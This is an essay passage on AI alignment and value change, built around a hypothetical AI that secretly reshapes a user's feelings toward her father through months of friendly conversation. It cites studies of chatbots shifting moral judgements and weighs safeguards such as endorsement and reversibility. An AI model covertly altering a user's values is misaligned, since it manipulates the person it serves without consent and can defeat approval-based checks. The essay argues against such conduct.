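Suppose Irene resents her father and often ignores his calls. Her idealized self would still want her to be someone who drops everything when he calls. An AI that targeted choices would make better arrangements for her father, while one that targeted dispositions would have a reason to change Irene into that person. It might do this through months of friendly, well-judged conversation, until one day he called and she took a taxi to him without thinking about it.

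There is already some evidence that AI systems can change people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a persuasive chatbot steered people towards stricter moral judgements in one condition and more lenient ones in another, with a third condition as a control. People rated how immoral acts were, and how much punishment they called for, at three points in time. Short conversations shifted their judgements in the intended direction, and the shifts lasted. Changing how someone rates an act is a much smaller change than making her love her father, but Irene's AI would have far more than one short conversation.

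*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI influences what people want, the less their choices show about their welfare. It therefore calls for stronger safeguards as the influence grows, including endorsement on reflection, disclosure, ways to contest and reverse changes in their wants, and independent measures of well-being.

Endorsement would be the easiest of these safeguards to satisfy. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as a kind of enlightenment. The new Irene might be sincerely grateful to her AI, and she would pass a test based only on her approval of the change. Reversibility is a better safeguard, but an odd one to apply to love. If Irene could go back to not caring about her father whenever she liked, people who press the condition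 objection would question how much she cared about him now.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people lose control to AI in real use, tries to separate distorted values from genuine moral learning. A change counts as learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically hers. This is a sensible test for opinions about politics or punishment, but love seldom begins that way, as children's love for their parents shows. Carlsmith notes that most people would have become attached to a different family or town if they had grown up there, and nobody thinks of this as brainwashing. Requiring thoughtful integration would therefore rule out much ordinary love, but requiring only a feeling of authenticity would let the new Irene pass.

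People may not yet know how to apply the word "manipulation" to her case. The AI told her no lies and made no threats. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that AIs will need to extend concepts like this one to unfamiliar cases in ways that people would accept on reflection. Until AIs can do this, there is good reason to let them protect the loving dispositions people already have, but not create new ones without being asked.

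Yudkowsky similarly suggests that it should be easy for people's distant, improved selves to veto something and hard for them to order it. Suppose those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. This would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Later in the essay, he moves this rule out of the initial design because he worries that it would make early mistakes too hard to undo. Under this rule, the AI must not let the nurse's timetable prevent visits Irene already wants to make, but it also must not make her a more devoted daughter without her knowledge.

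This caution might be bad for the resentful Irene, who may wish in ten years that someone had changed her while her father was alive. But she can ask for help, as Railton's tennis player did when he wanted to stop thinking about winning. The AI could then suggest that she start with a short visit and see how it goes. That would be slower than secretly changing her, and it might fail.

It is also possible that nobody can yet say what the idealized Irene would want. She might become brisk and practical about death if she learned more medicine first, or patient if she first spent a year among dying people. Carlsmith thinks that different ways of idealizing a person may produce different values, and that there may be no further fact that makes one of them the real standard. In the words of his essay's summary, "You have to actively create yourself, often in the here and now." He still thinks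 a person can learn from these possible selves, especially where they agree, but she has to decide how far to follow them.

Yudkowsky is closer to this than his talk of extrapolation suggests. Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, he wants the AI to leave their options open and wait. He also thinks people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated selves for answers. If Irene hasn't decided what sort of daughter to be, an AI built this way would tell her that her father was calling, but it wouldn't make that decision for her.
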